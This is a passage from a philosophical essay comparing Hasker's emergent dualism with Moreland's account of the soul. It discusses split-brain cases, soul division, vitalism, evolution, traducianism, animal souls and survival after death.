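A referee for Hershenov's paper suggested that once a soul has emerged, later neurons sustain it instead of producing another. This fits Hasker's view that the organism sustains the soul, and it accounts for ordinary growth. Hershenov replies that two suitable groups of neurons might mature at the same moment, and that in his case of the foetus both souls exist before the link forms. Nobody knows whether brains ever develop this way. If they do, Hasker needs a law that determines which soul survives. Hershenov prefers to say that God chooses, which would give a reason for the outcome but wouldn't let anyone predict it.

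Rickabaugh and Hershenov also disagree about how we know that there is only one soul. Rickabaugh says that each of us is aware of being a single self. Hershenov points out that this awareness cannot show there is only one soul, because if a brain had two, neither would be aware of the other's thoughts and each would take itself to be the only one. The objection to billions of souls per brain is instead that the idea is extravagant.

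### Split brains

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. Afterwards, a patient may be unable to name an object shown only to the right hemisphere but still able to pick it out with the left hand. *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* describes patients who often behave in experiments as if they were two conscious beings, but otherwise seem to be one person. Philosophers disagree about how to interpret these cases. According to *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain*, some hold that the patient still has a unified experience, even though its contents are not all available together for speech and reasoning.

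Hasker thinks that the conscious self can divide when its brain does, and that split-brain patients are arguably partial examples. He counts this as an advantage of his theory over traditional dualism. If a brain divided completely, he writes in *The Emergent Self*, there would be two "successors" to the original person. Dilley objects that two people cannot both be the person who existed before, and asks what would happen if someone then put the brain back together. Hasker admits that his theory faces questions about identity that Descartes's does not.

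Moreland holds that a soul cannot divide because it has no separable parts. He accepts that a soul can "fragment", but only in the sense that it functions in a poorly integrated way, and he gives split brains and multiple personality as examples. On this account, a split-brain patient is one person whose soul is working badly, which fits how these patients behave in daily life.

One of Hershenov's thought experiments supports this view, although he directs it at emergent dualism in general. An injury leaves a man's dreams and his waking thoughts in separate parts of his brain, with no memories passing between them. He watches a film of himself asleep, apparently having terrible nightmares. Hershenov expects the man would want to stop the nightmares for his own sake and not just out of pity for somebody else. If so, we think of him as one subject even though his experiences come from disconnected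 regions. This is evidence about how we think of ourselves, and someone who already believed that brains produce souls could reasonably say we are mistaken.

If a split-brain patient really has two separate streams of experience, then on Moreland's account one simple soul can see red in one stream and hear a note in the other without experiencing them together. A soul's simplicity therefore cannot fully explain why experiences come together. Moreland would also have to cite the connections in the brain, which Hasker already uses to explain the same thing. This does not refute the argument from the unity of consciousness, which requires only that a unified experience have a simple subject.

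Hasker's statements about whether the self can divide may be inconsistent. In a 2012 chapter, he wrote that the self could divide in some circumstances and that it is not simple in the way Descartes's soul is. In a 2016 chapter, he called it a simple substance that "cannot be divided into parts" and has no parts that are themselves substances. Rickabaugh, who quotes both passages, finds them perplexing and concludes that Hasker probably now thinks the soul is strictly simple.

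The statements are compatible if "dividing" means giving way to two new souls. Certain crystals can convert one photon into two photons of lower energy, although the original was not made of those two. A soul might likewise cease to exist and leave two successors without ever having had parts. This reading fits Hasker's word "successors", but then the original person does not survive. It also doesn't explain how a split-brain patient could be a partial example, since a soul without parts cannot be partly replaced and there must be either one soul or more than one.

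Hasker would do better to drop the claim that the soul cannot be divided and keep the claim that none of its parts is a substance. The woman at the concert must be undivided while she sees the light and hears the note, but nothing in her experience shows that she could never be divided. Rickabaugh's grounding argument would also lose some of its force, because he contrasts the brain with a soul that has no separable parts. Moreland could not make this concession, since he says we are directly aware of being indivisible.

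## Hasker's objections to Moreland's own account of the soul

Moreland gives the soul a much larger role than Hasker does: it builds and runs the body as well as thinking. Hasker considers this an improvement on Aquinas but thinks it conflicts with biology.

### What Moreland's theory gains over Aquinas's

In his 2013 lecture, Hasker compares a human foetus with a chimpanzee foetus. On Aquinas's theory, the chimpanzee never has an immaterial soul. Its soul is only the way its matter is organised, yet it grows into an animal that sees, suffers and has a complex social life. A human foetus that has not yet received its immaterial soul has very similar organs, so presumably it could develop just as far without one. A doctor watching when God supplied the soul would see nothing change. Hasker concludes that, in practice, the soul contributes only reason.

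Hasker thinks that denying animals immaterial souls also weakens the case that people have them. If a dog can feel pain, pursue a goal and have a unified experience without an immaterial soul, a dualist cannot use any of these abilities to show that people have one. That leaves Aquinas's followers with little except the argument that reasoning has no bodily organ, which is hard to accept given what scientists now know about the brain.

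Van Dyke (2009), in *Not Properly a Person*, points out that Aquinas makes the rational soul responsible for much more, including the growth of toenails and the liver's filtering of the blood. Hasker knows that the theory says this, but he objects that it makes no difference to biology, because the organs work exactly as they did under the animal soul that the human soul replaced.

Moreland avoids these problems because he holds that no living thing could grow, and no animal could feel, without a soul. He can also treat a dog's unified experience as evidence that it has a soul, as he does with a person's.

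### Whether the theory is a form of vitalism

Vitalism is the view that living things work as they do because of something in them that is not made of lifeless parts. The soul Moreland describes fits this description. Hasker points out that many prominent biologists were once vitalists, but almost all biologists abandoned the view about a century ago because it did not help their research.

Moreland replies that biologists were right to reject the cruder kinds of vitalism, which relied on assumptions he does not need. He prefers to call his own view organicism. It appeals to the way an organism's parts depend on one another and on the whole, to laws of growth particular to each species, and to an internal structure that determines what counts as normal functioning. Hasker answers that these features support only antireductionism, the view that chemistry alone cannot explain living things.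 A biologist can accept this view without believing in an immaterial thing that does the organising. Hasker thinks Moreland must either hope that a better vitalist research programme will succeed or say that the soul has no effects that biologists could observe.

A member of the audience objected that nearly all neuroscientists reject dualism, but Hasker does not think this is a reason to abandon it. He agreed that someone might revive vitalism and repeated that it had failed in practice. But nobody has learned anything about the brain by assuming that it generates a soul, so his own theory has no better research record than vitalism. He does have the advantage of a separate argument for the soul, from the unity of consciousness, which cannot be used to show that grass has a soul because grass has no experiences.

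The 2018 *Blackwell Companion* did little to advance this exchange. Oldhoff (2019) observed in a review that the contributors seem not to have read one another's chapters. Hasker's chapter against Thomistic dualism starts from Eleonore Stump's account of Aquinas, as his lecture did.

Moreland has since developed both options that Hasker offered him. In *The Soul, ID Research, and a Science-Engaged Theology*, he distinguishes organicism from a purely metaphysical theory. ("ID" stands for intelligent design, the view that some features of nature are evidence of a designer.) On the metaphysical theory, the soul explains why an organism is a single thing, why it stays the same thing as its matter changes, and why it belongs to its kind, but it does not compete with chemical explanations. On organicism, the soul also causes the body to develop as it does. Moreland calls it a "serious mistake"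 to classify organicism as vitalism, but he also says that more work is needed to distinguish it from the kinds of vitalism that biologists rightly rejected.

Moreland's evidence for organicism concerns the limits of DNA. He compares growing a body to building a house, which requires materials, a blueprint and an order of assembly, and argues that genes supply only the patterns for the materials. In some experiments, researchers replaced the nucleus of one species' egg with a nucleus from another species. The embryo could develop for a while like the egg's species, but then it died. Moreland also quotes the biologist H. F. Nijhout, who compares certain genes to the steering wheel of a car, which controls the car's direction but is not the driver.

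The experiments do show that the nucleus does not control development on its own. But an egg also contains proteins and RNA from the mother, which direct its earliest growth. After that, the embryo dies unless its genes work properly with the rest of the cell. None of this requires a soul. Nijhout's comparison doesn't require an immaterial driver either, since the cells of an organism could direct its growth by acting on one another. Moreland thinks the biologist Brian Goodwin may be describing the soul when he calls the organism a whole with its own principle of development. Hasker's reply about antireductionism applies here, because someone can believe in irreducible wholes without believing in souls.

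The purely metaphysical theory is safer, because no experiment could count against it. But it loses part of what Hasker admired. If chemistry can explain how the body grows, a biologist would see no difference between a body with a soul and one without. Hasker made the same complaint about Aquinas. Moreland could still use the argument from unified experience, since he would still deny that a dog's experiences belong to its matter.

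Moreland seems willing to make this retreat if he has to. Goetz reported asking him, on the drive to the lecture, whether he was aware from the inside of giving life to his body. Moreland said he was not, and that he would remain a dualist even if he became convinced that the soul only occupied the body and interacted with it. The charge of vitalism therefore threatens his account of what the soul does for the body, but not his main reasons for believing in a soul.

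### Fixed kinds of soul and evolution

Moreland holds that belonging to a kind is all or nothing, so that a thing either is a human person or is not. Hasker finds this hard to combine with evolution, in which one species gives rise to another by small steps. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the soul directs the body's growth in detail, organisms with importantly different bodies need different kinds of soul.
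2. One kind of soul cannot gradually turn into another.
3. If the DNA for a new organ appeared without the right kind of soul, it would do nothing, and natural selection would not preserve it.
4. So God would have to change the DNA and supply the new kind of soul at the same time.
5. Evolution would then not be a natural process.

The third step rules out a compromise in which a more advanced body evolves first and God then gives it a better soul. Hasker adds that this compromise would contradict Moreland's claim that the soul comes before the parts of the body. He expects Moreland to prefer progressive creation, the view that God makes new kinds of organisms from time to time, and to see no defect in that.

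As Hasker expected, Moreland did not back down. In his later article, Moreland writes that evolution cannot explain the gaps between species, because it is hard to see how one irreducible essence could evolve from another. He also wants biologists to stop defining species by similarity or by branching diagrams of ancestry. But the fossil and DNA evidence that species share ancestors does not depend on any theory of the soul. Anyone who accepts it can reverse Moreland's reasoning and conclude that fixed essences do not direct the growth of bodies.

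Hasker's third step is too strong as it stands. Moreland compares a gene to a painter's brush, and the same painter produces a different picture with a different brush. By this reasoning, a mutation could darken a moth's wings without a new kind of soul, and natural selection could preserve the mutation.

The same difficulty arises when such changes accumulate. Suppose a fin turns into a leg over millions of years. If the same kind of soul could use every altered gene, the soul's nature would not determine the body's form, contrary to Moreland's view. Hasker says that if it could not, some mutation would be useless until a new kind of soul arrived. Moreland could reply that his kinds are much broader than the species biologists recognise, and Hasker grants that the two need not match. But the broader the kinds are, the less a soul's kind can explain about the details of a particular body.

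### Whether Moreland is an emergent dualist too

Hasker directs these criticisms at the version of Moreland's theory in which God creates each soul. He says Moreland really believes the other version, traducianism, in which the soul comes from the parents. Hasker considers traducianism a form of emergent dualism and jokingly welcomed Moreland to the club. But in his 2010 article, Moreland sets out both versions and says he is not arguing for either. His later statement that a new human person exists from conception is consistent with both versions.

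Moreland rejects the early Christian writer Tertullian's version of traducianism, on which a child's soul is a fragment of the father's, because he thinks a soul has no separable parts. He takes seriously another version, on which the "soulish potentialities" of egg and sperm become actual at fertilisation and the resulting soul begins to direct the embryo's growth.

Moreland uses the same potentialities to explain both identical twins and starfish. A piece of a starfish can grow into a complete animal. On his account, the original soul loses no part of itself, and the new soul comes from potentialities in the severed piece.

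Cloning does not even require a sperm. Technicians put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed. Moreland again says that the cells turn out to have the necessary potentialities.

The account is consistent, but it has the same weakness that Rickabaugh finds in emergence. Attributing soulish potentialities to a cell means that a soul can come from it, but doesn't explain how. Cloning also shows that these potentialities cannot be unique to sperm, since the nucleus of an ordinary body cell is enough when it is inside an egg.

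Hasker is right in a broad sense, because on the traducian view a new immaterial thing arises when living materials come together in the right way, and God doesn't have to create it separately. Hasker even suggests that his own theory attributes less to matter than Moreland's traducian view does. This is plausible in one respect, since he thinks only a working nervous system can produce a soul, while the traducian thinks a single fertilised cell is enough.

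But the traducian starts with egg and sperm from parents who already have souls, not with ordinary matter, whereas Hasker thinks the atoms in a brain have the power to help produce a soul wherever they came from. The traducian therefore still has to explain where the first souls came from. Moreland argues that life could not arise from matter that lacked the potential to be alive. Hasker can agree, because he thinks matter always had the potential for minds.

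The two views also differ on which living things have souls and when they get them. A starfish has nerves but no brain. Moreland thinks it has a soul because it is alive, and on the traducian view a severed piece will have a soul as soon as it is a new organism. For Hasker, a starfish would have a soul only if its nerves were complex enough to generate one, and the new animal would have to grow such nerves before it had a soul.

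Hasker and Moreland disagree most about what happens after the soul begins to exist. Hasker writes that the soul depends on the brain's chemical material "both for its origin and its continuance". Peoples, in *William Hasker at the Bridge of Death*, stresses that this kind of emergence never finishes, unlike a birth, after which a child can outlive its mother. The traducian soul is much more like the child, because egg and sperm give rise to it, but from then on the body depends on the soul. Hasker's joke is fair about how the soul might begin on Moreland's account, but not about how it continues to exist.

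### Animal souls and life after death

Hasker objects to soul-creationism in general because it would require God to make an enormous number of souls. In his essay "Souls, Beastly and Human", he discusses polyps, small water animals that can regrow from pieces. He finds unappealing the idea of God standing by with a fresh supply of souls whenever a naturalist cuts up a polyp. *Safe House Souls*, a reply to the essay, suggests that God could have planned every body and its soul in a single act of creation whose effects appear over time. God would then not have to react to each cut, but he would still be the direct source of every soul.

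Moreland is committed to more souls than most dualists because he believes every living thing has one. This seemingly includes the bacteria in a person's gut, which he does not count as parts of the person. Whenever one of these bacteria divided, either God would have to create another soul or the dividing cell would have to produce one. But this view does let Moreland say exactly which things have souls.

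Hasker claims that animals pose no problem for his theory, but he cannot say how simple an animal can be and still have a soul. *Safe House Souls* makes this point about flies and mosquitoes, and Goetz makes it about evolution. They are right that Hasker has no advantage here over a dualist who cannot say which animals God gives souls to.

Goetz goes further and says God intrudes on evolution in both theories, either by making souls directly or by giving matter the power to make them. He suggests that choosing between them may be a matter of taste. This overlooks a difference between the theories. If God gave matter its powers when he created it, those powers are among the conditions under which evolution occurs, and he need not interrupt it later.

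Rickabaugh thinks that Hasker merely prefers that God not intervene billions of times to create souls. He replies that Hasker's God must intervene just as often to preserve souls between death and resurrection. This would be a good answer if Hasker objected to direct acts of God as such. But God could preserve human souls without preserving those of mosquitoes, while a soul-creationist who thinks mosquitoes have souls needs God to create every one, which requires far more interventions. Few Christians expect God to act specially when a mosquito hatches, though they do expect it when he raises the dead.

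Moreland thinks that a soul can exist without its body and that plants have souls. If the soul of a blade of grass does not last forever, he also needs to explain why it ends when the grass dies. Hasker can say that the souls of animals end when their brains stop working unless God keeps those souls in existence.

Human survival after death is still harder for Hasker to explain. He argues against physicalists that God could not bring back a person who had completely ceased to exist. Peoples, who defends physicalism, replies that a soul which depends on the brain should also cease to exist when the brain does. He thinks Hasker's theory of human nature is incompatible with his theory of life after death. This is a serious objection to Hasker's suggestion that the soul might become able to exist on its own, since the magnetic field to which he compares the soul does not outlast the magnet.

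The problem is less serious if God takes over from the brain. Peoples allows that something other than a brain, perhaps an act of God, could support the same emergent mind. If God began to do this at the moment of death, the soul would never cease to exist, so God would not have to recreate it. The soul would still depend on something else, as Hasker says it always has.

On Moreland's account, the soul does not need this help to exist, but it may need help to think. In describing his metaphysical theory, Moreland quotes the historian Dennis Des Chene, who says that the human soul by its nature requires a body to use all its powers, including reason. Such a soul could survive death but remain unconscious until the resurrection, unless God enabled it to think without a brain.
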